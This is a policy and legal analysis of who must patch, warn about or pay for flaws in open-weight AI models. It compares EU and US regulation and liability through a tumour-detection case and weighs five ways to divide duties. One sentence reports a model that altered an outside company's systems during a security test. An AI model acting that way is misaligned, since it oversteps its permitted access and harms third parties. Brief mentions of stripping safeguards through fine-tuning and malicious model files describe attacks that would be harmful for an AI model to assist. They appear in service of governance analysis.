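Flaw B falls largely outside the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a "cyber threat" can exploit, and flaw B needs no attacker. EU law defines cyber threats broadly enough to include harmful events and circumstances, so a lawyer could argue that the wrong type of machine counts as a cyber threat. But the reporting duty still wouldn't apply, because it requires a malicious actor. If a saboteur had mislabelled the scans, there would be a much stronger case for treating the same fault as a cybersecurity matter.

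The Act does not apply to the commercial scanner, because Article 2(2) excludes products covered by the EU's medical device rules, which have their own security requirements. Even flaw A therefore falls under medical device law. The exclusion also removes the duty in Article 13(6) to share a fix upstream, so the company scanning patients would not have to tell its supplier about flaw A, although the company selling software for mice would.

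### Medical device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 makes the manufacturer, the company that markets the scanner under its own name, responsible for corrective action. Using a free model does not transfer that duty to the university. If the manufacturer has reason to believe that the scanner does not comply with the regulation, Article 10 requires it to correct, withdraw or recall the device immediately. The duty covers scientific faults as well as security flaws.

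If a clinic tells the manufacturer that the scanner has missed several tumours, the manufacturer must investigate whether the device's performance contributed. A missed tumour can be a serious incident if the delay in treatment led, or might have led, to a serious decline in the patient's health. Article 87 requires the manufacturer to report such incidents to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious threat to public health.

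If the manufacturer then changes the scanner to reduce the danger, it must report that too and send users a field safety notice, which explains the problem and what to do about it. The manufacturer knows its customers, so the notice should reach clinics that the university could not have found.

The Regulation does not, however, require the manufacturer to tell the university or the hospital that labelled the scans. The manufacturer reports mainly to authorities and to those who supply or use the device. It might contact the university anyway to get corrected weights, but it would have little reason to if it had solved the problem by adjusting its own product.

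A hospital can also become responsible by making its own diagnostic tool from a free derivative. Article 5(5) exempts health institutions from much of the Regulation for devices they make and use themselves, provided, among other conditions, that they review their clinical experience and take any corrective action needed. Such a hospital has to act on flaw B itself, with no manufacturer to send it a notice.

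### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The tumour model could be excluded while researchers use it to study scans, but a scanner that diagnoses patients is not, even if it contains the same weights.

A separate exemption for free and open-source AI systems does not cover high-risk ones. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. The scanner's manufacturer would then be the provider, which has most of the duties, including corrective action. Companies that supply parts of a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical help it needs. Article 25 exempts those who publish free and open-source components from this requirement, so the university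 would not have to help the manufacturer trace flaw B.

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Even then, most reports about the scanner will go through the medical device system. Providers of high-risk AI must generally report serious incidents within 15 days, but for medical devices, Article 73 requires these reports only for breaches of fundamental rights.

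General-purpose models have been under separate rules since August 2025. Unlike a tumour detector, these models can competently perform many different tasks. The Commission suggested two tests in its July 2025 guidelines: whether training took more than 10²³ computing operations, and whether the model can generate text, speech, images or video. The DNA model Evo 2 would pass the first test but probably not the second.

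Under the EU AI Act, providers of free and open-source general-purpose models do not have to supply the technical documentation that other providers must, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Only providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and publishing the weights does not exempt them.

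Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified version. The guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 30,000 GPU-hours to train, a modifier using the same hardware would need more than 10,000, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. Even above the threshold, the modifier's duties cover only the modification. The threshold is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is, because removing a model's safeguards can take very little computing.

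### The United States

US federal law imposes no general duty to patch software or AI models, so the university could learn of either flaw and leave the files unchanged without breaking a federal patching rule. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices, such as advertising a security feature that does not work, but it generally has no authority over genuine non-profits.

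As in Europe, medical devices have stricter rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a manufacturer to report within 30 days of learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The limit falls to five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

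Since 2023, companies seeking approval for a device that can connect to the internet have also needed a plan for finding and fixing security vulnerabilities, including after sale. This requirement would cover flaw A in a new scanner. For flaw B, the manufacturer would usually start a recall voluntarily. Repairing devices already in use can count as a recall. If the manufacturer makes a correction to reduce a health risk, it must report the correction within ten working days of starting it. The FDA can order a recall if a device would probably cause serious harm or death.

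State laws on advanced AI cover very few scientific models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither law obliges developers to repair copies that people have already downloaded.

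Even the largest scientific models are well below California's threshold. The biggest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per nucleotide, its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly one forty-fifth of the threshold. If someone found a dangerous capability in a model of that size, California's law would not require its developers to report it.

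## Who pays when an unpatched model causes harm?

Liability law decides who compensates people after an injury. A manufacturer that meets every reporting deadline can still owe an injured patient money, and a university can be sued over a model it has no legal duty to patch. The EU is replacing its rules on defective products in December 2026. In the United States, liability depends mainly on each state's statutes and court decisions.

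### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets out what national laws on defective products must contain. It covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December. A scanner sold earlier generally stays under the old rules from 1985, even if it injures someone years later.

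Liability under the Directive does not depend on fault. A patient must prove that the scanner was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Januschewsky (2026) writes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that lawyers used to dispute whether software was a product. The Directive lists software as a product and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

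Only individuals can claim under the Directive. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use for work. A patient whose cancer spread because of flaw B could claim, but a clinic could not if an attacker used flaw A to wipe its records. Member states cannot cap the compensation, and a manufacturer cannot exclude its liability to the patient by contract.

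Few patients could show what went wrong inside a neural network, so the Directive makes proof easier. Once a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The Directive's introduction gives machine learning as an example of this. The manufacturer can still try to rebut the presumption.

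A company that makes a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. Their liability is joint and several, so the injured person can demand full compensation from either. If a court awards a patient €200,000 for harm caused by a defective scanner and the component maker is bankrupt, the scanner manufacturer pays all of it.

The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a product is liable for the software's defects, but the software's developer is not. This exclusion protects the university in the tumour project. If a court decided that weights were not software, or that restrictions in the licence meant they were not free, the university would still have a defence, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it never placed on the market, and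 non-commercial supply does not count as placing it on the market.

A hospital that builds its own diagnostic tool from a free derivative is in a weaker position, because the Directive also covers people who make a product for their own use and put it into service commercially. Publicly funded services can count as commercial.

### When the missing update is the defect

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect consists of a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety" and supplying them was within the manufacturer's control. The Directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer that could have provided one and didn't may have to pay for the resulting injuries.

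This rule matters most for products that were safe when sold. For example, if an upgrade to a mammography machine's image-processing software made an AI reader miss tumours, the AI's manufacturer could not defend itself by pointing out that the AI had worked well when it was sold.

The rule matters less than it seems to for flaw B, because the defect already existed when the manufacturer sold the scanner. The wrong labels had affected the weights by then. The manufacturer would instead need to argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, not on what the manufacturer knew.

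It is unclear which date counts for the defence. Article 11 refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". If the period of control counts, a manufacturer that can still update its scanners loses the defence once someone publishes a warning. If the manufacturer can choose between the two, ignorance of the flaw when the product reached the market could protect it permanently. The first reading seems more convincing because the introductory paragraph that explains the defence mentions only the period of control. However, a later introductory paragraph mentions both, and courts have yet to rule. Member states can also drop the defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

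### Who controls weights after a download?

Under Article 4, a manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, either itself or through someone else. The scanner manufacturer clearly has control if it can send new software to clinics. The case is harder for a company that publishes weights as part of its business, perhaps to attract customers to a paid service, and so cannot rely on the exclusion for free software.

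That company can post corrected weights beside the old ones. On a broad reading, this counts as an ability to supply updates, so the company still controls every copy. On a narrow reading, it does not, because the company cannot install anything on other people's computers and may not know who has a copy. The Directive's introduction suggests a compromise, in which a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing update if it supplied one and the owner failed to install it. A developer would then have a defence against claims about later defects only if it had posted a repair.

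Liability for derivatives is harder to determine. A manufacturer also has control over a modification that it "authorises or consents to", and an open licence expressly authorises everyone to modify the weights. Taken literally, that wording could make a commercial developer liable for changes made by people it doesn't know.

A court would have good reasons to avoid that result. Under the Directive, a manufacturer does not consent to someone adding a component merely by making it technically possible or by not prohibiting it. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially is liable as a manufacturer. That rule would hardly ever apply to open models if every open licence amounted to control. Still, a licence grants permission, which goes further than not prohibiting something, and courts have not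 decided whether that is enough.

### How many countries have adopted the rules?

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and most were not close to finishing in late summer. Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany has since become at least the fourth to finish. Its law passed parliament on 8 October and was officially published on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Slovakia and the Netherlands were also well advanced in the summer, so more than four may have finished. Austria still had no government bill on 4 December.

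If a country misses the deadline for putting the Directive into national law, a patient there generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible, and the patient may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay, but both routes are more complicated than suing under a national law that implements the Directive.

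The Directive does not affect negligence claims under national law, which are the main way to hold the university liable. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made such claims easier to prove. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, which the centre-right opposed.

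### What a patient must prove in the United States

US product liability is mostly state law. Courts often draw on the Restatements of Torts, which are summaries of case law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. The Restatements bind a court only where it has adopted them.

To win a negligence case, a patient must show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, failed to take that care and thereby caused the injury. Giving a model away does not automatically remove the duty. Against a commercial seller, the patient can also claim that the product was defective. The seller is strictly liable if the product departed from its intended design, but for a faulty design, many states require the patient to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. Flaw B could be either kind of defect, because nobody intended the labels to be wrong but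 every copy of the model is the same.

The scanner is clearly a product, but the weights alone may not be. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a charitable foundation's risk-scoring algorithm for pretrial release decisions was not a product under New Jersey law. The court reasoned that the foundation did not distribute the algorithm commercially and that the algorithm was neither a tangible object nor similar to one. That reasoning would help the university. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida allowed product claims about a chatbot app to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The app was a commercial service, so the two rulings do not necessarily conflict.

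Many states also recognise a duty to warn after sale. Under section 10 of the Restatement on products liability, a commercial seller or distributor must warn if a reasonable one would, which depends on four conditions:

- it knows or should know of a substantial risk
- it can identify the people to warn, who are probably unaware of the risk
- it can reach them effectively, and they can act on the warning
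- the risk is serious enough to justify the effort

A register of users would make the second and third conditions easier to meet, so a developer that keeps one but fails to use it could face greater legal exposure. Under section 11, a seller has no general duty to recall a product unless the law requires it or the seller starts a recall voluntarily and handles it carelessly.

Under Section 5, component suppliers are liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if they took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration caused the defect. A supplier of a sound component is not liable just because someone else used it badly. Flaw B is in the model itself, so the first rule could apply to a company that sold the model or a derivative. It is much less clear that the rule applies to a university that gave the model away.

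### Suing laboratories and universities

A public institution may escape liability even if it was careless. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for the negligence of federal employees, but it doesn't allow strict liability claims. It also excludes decisions that involve policy judgment, such as whether to spend a limited budget on repairs or new research. That exclusion would not apply if staff ignored a binding federal rule requiring them to publish a warning within five days, because the rule left them no choice. Anyone who wants to sue must first file a claim with the agency, normally within two years.

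Contractors run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, and the Act does not cover contractors. A harmed patient would usually sue the contractor under ordinary state law, though some contractors can share the government's protection when they follow its detailed specifications.

Unlike private universities, state universities usually share their state's immunity from lawsuits, except where the state has agreed to be sued. In Texas, for example, a claim against a state university over such an injury must generally involve the use of tangible property, and damages are limited to $250,000 per person. The Texas Supreme Court held in 1994 that information in medical records is not tangible property, and a court could easily treat model weights the same way. Since a 2019 U.S. Supreme Court ruling, a patient also cannot sue a state without its consent in another state's courts.

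An "as is" clause in the model's licence is a weaker defence. The patient never accepted the licence, and under section 18 of the Restatement, disclaimers do not defeat valid product claims for injuries to people. The clause may work against the scanner manufacturer, which accepted the licence of the model or derivative it used. No court appears to have decided whether the clause also prevents the manufacturer from recovering part of a patient's damages from the university.

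### Bills that could change US law

Two Senate bills from 2025 would change these rules in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain technical information and keep it up to date. Each bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Law360's *Product Liability's Regulatory & Legislative Recap So Far* reports that lawmakers proposed further AI safeguards in the summer and early autumn of 2026.

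Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the injury.

### The tumour case in the EU

Suppose the consortium publishes corrected weights and a warning about flaw B. The manufacturer does nothing. Six months later, a hospital examines a patient with one of the manufacturer's scanners, bought in 2027. The scanner and the radiologist both miss a tumour, and the delay means the patient needs much harsher treatment.

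The patient must show that the defect made a difference, because even a sound model misses some tumours. Suppose that on the affected type of machine, the flawed model misses 50 of every 100 tumours, and the corrected model would find 40 of those 50. There is then an 80% chance that the corrected model would have found this patient's tumour. An expert could also run the corrected model on the patient's stored scan, which would be better evidence.

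| Who the patient can sue | Ground | Main defence | From whom it can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner manufacturer | The Directive, without fault | Nobody could have discovered the flaw | The derivative's maker, if it sold the derivative; perhaps the treating hospital |
| Derivative's maker | The Directive if it sold the derivative, otherwise negligence | It supplied the derivative non-commercially, or took reasonable care | Depends on national law and contracts |
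| University and its partners | Negligence under national law | They warned users and offered a repair | Each other, under the consortium agreement or national law |
| Treating hospital | Medical negligence under national law | It had no reason to distrust the scanner | Perhaps the manufacturer |

The patient's most obvious claim is against the manufacturer. After six months of public warning, the manufacturer would struggle to show that nobody could have discovered the flaw. The warning and the error rates behind it are strong evidence that the old weights were defective, though the existence of better weights does not prove this by itself. Under Article 13, a third party's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so it cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the radiologist.

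The manufacturer would still have to compensate the patient if it had sent out an update and the treating hospital had not installed it. That could excuse the manufacturer from liability for a defect that arose later, but flaw B was in the scanner from the start. After paying the patient, the manufacturer could try to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law.

The manufacturer is unlikely to recover anything from the university. Article 14 allows claims only against others who are liable under the Directive, and the licence probably excludes most contract claims. If a small company made the derivative, the manufacturer may also have agreed not to seek money from that company. The Directive allows such agreements with small software makers, but they do not affect the patient's rights.

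### The same case in the United States

| Who the patient can sue | Ground | Main defence | From whom it can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner manufacturer | Defective product, negligence, failure to warn | Federal approval of the scanner may block state claims | The derivative's maker or treating hospital, depending on the state |
| Derivative's maker | Defective component if it sold the derivative; negligence | It was not a commercial seller, or the weights are not a product | Others at fault, depending on the state |
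| University | Negligence | Immunity if public; otherwise, its warning | Its partners, if the agreement allows it |
| National laboratory | Negligence, against the United States or the contractor | It only supplied computing time | Its partners, if the agreement allows it |
| Treating hospital and radiologist | Malpractice | They met the professional standard of care | The manufacturer, depending on the state |

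The manufacturer's best defence may be that federal law blocks the patient's claims, regardless of any flaw in the model. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law blocks many state-law claims about devices that have been through the FDA's most demanding approval process. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims about a device that the FDA cleared because it was similar to an existing one. Most AI imaging products take this easier route, so this defence would probably fail.

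The published warning then becomes evidence that the manufacturer knew or should have known of the risk. The manufacturer can often meet its duty to warn by informing doctors instead of patients, but here it informed neither. A federal rule of evidence bars using repairs made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect, but it would not exclude the corrected weights, because they came out before this patient's scan.

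The patient may have more trouble proving that the delay caused the harm. If the chance of survival was 40% with prompt treatment and the delay cut it to 20%, the patient would probably have died even with prompt treatment. Massachusetts allows compensation for a lost chance like this in malpractice cases, but Texas does not. It is also unclear whether a state that allows such claims against doctors would allow them against the manufacturer of an AI scanner.

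In many states, each defendant pays only its own share of the damages, at least in some cases. If a jury finds a public university 20% responsible and the university is immune, the patient may not recover that 20%. In a state with full joint and several liability, the manufacturer might have to pay it instead, and usually could not recover it from the university.

### If nobody had issued a warning

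In the EU, the patient would still have a claim against the manufacturer, because liability does not depend on fault. The manufacturer would have a better argument that nobody could have discovered the flaw, but it would still be fairly weak. Testing the scanner separately on each type of machine would probably have exposed the missed tumours, even if it did not reveal the wrong labels. The treating hospital would have a stronger defence, because it had no notice of the problem.

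The university's liability for negligence under national law depends partly on why it gave no warning. If it did not know about the flaw, the patient would have to show that it built or tested the model carelessly. If it knew and kept quiet, the patient's claim would be much stronger. It would still not be liable under the Directive, which excludes non-commercial free software even when the developer has concealed a defect.

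In the United States, the patient would lose the best evidence that the manufacturer knew of the danger and would have to rely more on the manufacturer's failure to test. The university's silence could count against it, especially if others had relied on its promise to monitor the model. But section 10 applies to commercial sellers and distributors, and courts have not settled whether anyone who publishes model weights for free has a similar duty to warn. A public university could be immune even if it had known about the missed tumours for months.

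## How should the duty be divided?

Under current law, the scanner manufacturer has most of the duties in the tumour case and the university has few. Many people who write about open models would instead assign the duties to the original developers, whoever controls each choice, those who modify or integrate the model, the hubs, or a publicly funded steward. Most have large general-purpose models in mind, so their arguments do not always apply to a tumour detector.

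### The original developers

The developers know how they trained the model, and others could copy it only because they published it. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whether or not they release the weights. One example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered an outside company's systems during a security test. In August 2026 Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should excuse less thorough testing.

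*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) supports this view with the history of image generators. In April 2022, OpenAI released DALL-E 2 as a hosted service after filtering sexual images out of its training data. The researchers know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make sexual images of real people. Four months later, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion with a filter that users could easily switch off, and people soon used it to build tools for making such images. The comparison suggests that a developer's choices matter, but OpenAI both filtered the data and kept the weights private, so it is hard to tell which helped more.

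The usual objection is that other people can remove any safeguards developers add. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. MacCarthy replies that fine-tuning can remove safeguards from closed models too, and that this risk is no reason for developers to leave safeguards out.

A more practical objection to making developers patch a scientific model is that their grant may have ended and their team may have broken up by the time someone finds a flaw. They can more reasonably take on duties before release, while they still have money and staff, such as testing the tumour model on each type of machine.

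### Whoever controls each choice

Dries Buytaert founded Drupal, a free program for building websites, and supports open weights. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) would hold developers responsible for testing and release, distributors for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for how they deploy a model, and users for deliberate misuse. Drupal already works similarly. Its security team prepares a fix privately, then publishes it with an advisory, but website owners have to install it. Buytaert also compares this division of responsibility to road safety, where carmakers certify their vehicles, drivers need a licence, and in many US states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

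This approach avoids giving people duties they cannot carry out, but it can leave no one leading the repair. For flaw B, the hospital controls the labels, the laboratory controls the computers and the university controls the download page, so each could do its own part and wait for the others. A party might also escape a duty by giving up control, such as by closing the account through which it publishes the model.

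Buytaert accepts that several parties can be responsible for the same harm, which partly answers the problem of waiting. The principle could also cover the choice to publish without a steward, since the university controlled that choice. The university would then remain responsible for the lack of a steward even if it had since lost the password.

### Modifiers and integrators

The university may not know that its model is in a scanner, but the manufacturer knows which machines the scanner works with and which clinics bought it. OpenUK's *Cyber Regulation Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies selling products that contain free software earn something from it, while the people who maintain the software often do not. OpenUK, which represents the UK's open-source industry, therefore wants most of the duties to stay with commercial manufacturers.

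*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) assesses three policies for people who fine-tune or otherwise modify someone else's general-purpose model. It does not consider companies that use a model unchanged.

| Policy | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate modifiers directly | Regulators can act against a dangerous modification, and modifiers know what they must do | There are thousands of modifiers, the costs fall hardest on small ones, and many know too little about the original model |
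| Make original developers reduce the risks of modification | Regulators have fewer companies to supervise, and some already take such measures | Developers cannot foresee every change, might forbid modification altogether, and have few workable measures once weights are open |
| Clarify liability law or publish voluntary guidance | The regulatory regime stays small | Liability law acts only after harm, which victims may struggle to trace to a developer, and modifiers can ignore guidance |

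Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and making any rules for original developers cover the risks of modification. They would add duties for modifiers only if too much risk remained, so they give this third answer limited support. They also found surprisingly few verified cases of a modification causing harm, perhaps because the link is hard to prove.

Their suggested test would regulate a modifier only if the original model is already regulated. The modifier must also have knowingly and significantly weakened the model's safeguards, or have other reasons to think the change created an unacceptable risk. Such a modifier would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable. The test would cover people who remove safeguards with too little computing to reach the EU's threshold, a gap that *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also criticises. It would not cover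 the makers of the 40 derivatives, because the tumour model is not a regulated general-purpose model.

The main objection to relying on modifiers is that they may lack the information they need. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a new documentation template on the assumption that documents will be lost or become outdated as models pass from one maker to the next.

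Other industries have dealt with similar problems. Williams and colleagues describe how anyone who makes a major change to a certified aircraft must show that the whole aircraft is still safe, not just the new part. Under EU food law, each business must know who supplied an ingredient and which businesses it then supplied. A similar rule for models would let the university warn a modifier about flaw B, and the modifier warn the manufacturer, without anyone having a complete list of users. The rule would require a record of every download by a business, which public hubs do not keep.

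### Model hubs

There are far fewer hubs than modifiers or users, and most popular models pass through them. Kamachee and colleagues counted videos on Civitai, a hub for image and video models, and found that one family of open models, Wan 2.x, accounted for 94% of the sexual videos in their comparison. Wan also accounted for 91% of the other videos, so the 94% figure is weak evidence about whether Wan attracts misuse. But the two figures show that a decision about one family can affect most of what people make on a hub. Kamachee and colleagues accept that determined users will get around restrictions, but argue that the extra effort required still reduces harm.

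*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how hard such decisions can be. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who later proposed the revised licence without an update clause, uploaded a model trained on abusive forum posts to Hugging Face. The company had no content policy for such a case. Its chief executive first suggested leaving the model up with more warnings and no online demonstration, but the company then blocked all access.

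Hubs may also lack the staff for this work. Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees when Gorwa and Veale wrote, and they conclude that hubs "cannot – and should not" try to check every model for every harm. People can also copy the files elsewhere. After Meta limited its first LLaMA model to researchers, others put it on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Gorwa and Veale propose bringing in outside help. Standard "evidence packs" would tell complainants what they must show, and there would be more funding and a way to appeal. For flaw B, a pack could ask for the number of tumours found and missed on each type of machine. Gorwa and Veale doubt that EU law would require a hub to act on evidence that takes scientific analysis to verify, so a hub that received the pack might still have no legal duty to do anything.

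Hubs have less excuse for neglecting malicious files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model* (2026) compared several hubs and found none that fully isolates a model's custom code while it loads. One of them, OpenMMLab, has people review models before publication, which is practical only for a small collection.

Hubs could also look for derivatives with no named parent model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes methods for identifying a variant's base model and for putting a hidden mark in the weights. People can defeat both with some effort, but the maker of a tumour-detecting derivative would have little reason to try.

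### A publicly funded steward

Everyone who uses a shared model benefits from its upkeep, so each user has a reason to let someone else pay. In May 2026, OpenForum Europe's *European Industry and Civil Society Call for Open Source Maintenance Funding* asked the EU for a fund to maintain important open-source software. The signatories, including GitHub, Mozilla, Mercedes-Benz and the open-source office of the physics laboratory CERN, wanted at least €350 million over seven years, or €50 million a year. For comparison, the European Commission estimates EU spending on mostly American proprietary IT products and services at €264 billion a year.

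The Commission adopted part of the idea in June 2026. It plans an "Open Source Maintenance Instrument" to support the upkeep and security of essential components, and a European capacity to fork projects. It also wants ENISA to help list the software Europe most depends on. The Open Source Initiative had warned that without enough maintenance funding, components could become less secure or be left without maintainers. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, welcomed the plan.

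It is doubtful whether the plan would help the tumour project. The Commission defines open source as software under OSI-approved licences, a definition that may not cover model weights, although the same strategy supports the development of open-source AI models. It is also unsettled, as OpenUK points out, whether the new instrument will have enough money to matter. FSFE's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026) argues that the strategy will need binding rules and long-term funding to succeed.

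A more basic objection is that taxpayers would pay for repairs while companies such as the scanner manufacturer kept the profits. A fund could reduce this problem by concentrating on components that many organisations need and by asking commercial users to contribute. But to repair flaw B, a public steward would need more than money. It would also need the hospital's corrected labels and permission to use the scans, preferably agreed before the model's release.

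### Would heavy duties stop universities from sharing models?

The best evidence comes from the first draft of the Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Commission published in September 2022. It did not mention open-source foundations and left "commercial activity" undefined, so volunteers and non-profits feared they would count as manufacturers. OpenUK reports that the consultation drew 131 responses, 18 of which shared the Open Source Initiative's concerns to some degree. Critics included Microsoft, GitHub and the Python Software Foundation. The software company Sonatype warned that organisations running free public repositories alongside paid services might have to close the repositories to EU users.

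These were predictions about a draft that never took effect, and they often came from organisations with an interest in lighter rules. After 18 months of lobbying, the final law excluded non-commercial free software and created a role with lighter duties, the open-source software steward. In OpenUK's report, Mirko Boehm of Linux Foundation Europe calls part of the early reaction alarmist, though to some extent necessary to get policymakers' attention. Boehm now has few worries about the law. OpenUK's chief executive, Amanda Brock, is still concerned about individuals and small businesses that give code away and earn money from related services.

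Fear of attack has apparently led at least one public body to withdraw code, even without a new legal duty. Britain's National Health Service decided to close its open repositories, which OpenUK criticises as an overreaction to AI models that are good at finding vulnerabilities.

None of this shows how many universities would stop publishing models if they had to maintain them. The protests suggest that the size of the duty matters, because the critics mainly feared taking on a manufacturer's full obligations for software that earned them nothing. A duty to keep a working contact address and publish warnings would cost a university far less than a duty to retrain the model whenever someone found a fault.

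### Three flaws, five answers

The five answers are easier to tell apart when applied to particular flaws. The table applies them to flaws A and B from the tumour case, and to a published biology model that turns out to help people design toxins.

| Who should act | Hostile file (flaw A) | Mislabelled scans (flaw B) | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developers | Publish a safe file and a warning | Retrain, if they still have the data, money and staff | Test before release; little they can do afterwards |
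| Whoever controls each choice | Developers publish the fix, hubs check files, users install it | Each party does its part, but nobody has to lead | Developers answer for the decision to release |
| Modifiers and integrators | Convert their own copies | Stop the affected use and retest their own versions | Careful ones add safeguards; malicious ones will not |
| Hubs | Block the file and warn its users | Pass on the warning, but cannot confirm the fault | Remove the model and slow its spread |
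| Funded steward | Repair the file if the maintainer has gone | Pay for retraining and organise it, with the hospital's help | Pay for testing before release |

The five answers are compatible in the case of the hostile file. The fix takes little effort and the work is easy to divide, so the main disagreement is over who steps in when the maintainer has gone. A hub or a funded steward could do that without the original team.

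The five options differ much more in the case of the mislabelled scans. Relying on the manufacturer would protect its patients soonest, because it could switch off the AI score for the affected machines within days. But the published model would still have the fault, and other people would keep downloading it. The developers could fix the original if the consortium still existed. Only a funded steward would have the main job of bringing the hospital, the laboratory and the university together, and scientific models don't yet have one.

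No one can do much about the dangerous capability after release, so the dispute is over who must prove what beforehand. Buytaert would let developers publish by default. A government could block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open model made catastrophic harm that much easier. In *Beyond the binary*, the Centre for Future Generations puts the burden of proof on developers, arguing that they should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can reduce its risks effectively. If tests of the biology model were inconclusive, Buytaert's rule would allow its release and the Centre's would not.

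They also disagree about whether a ban would work. MacCarthy argues that a US ban could reach hubs and cloud companies, which would make a dangerous model much harder for ordinary users to get. Buytaert would oppose a ban that merely moved the downloads to another country.

Staged release is a partial compromise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers can give a model to increasingly large groups and look for problems before releasing it to everyone. A university could begin with vetted researchers, which would also give it a list of people to warn. The method works only if the university is willing to stop when a test goes badly, because publishing the weights at the last stage can't be undone.
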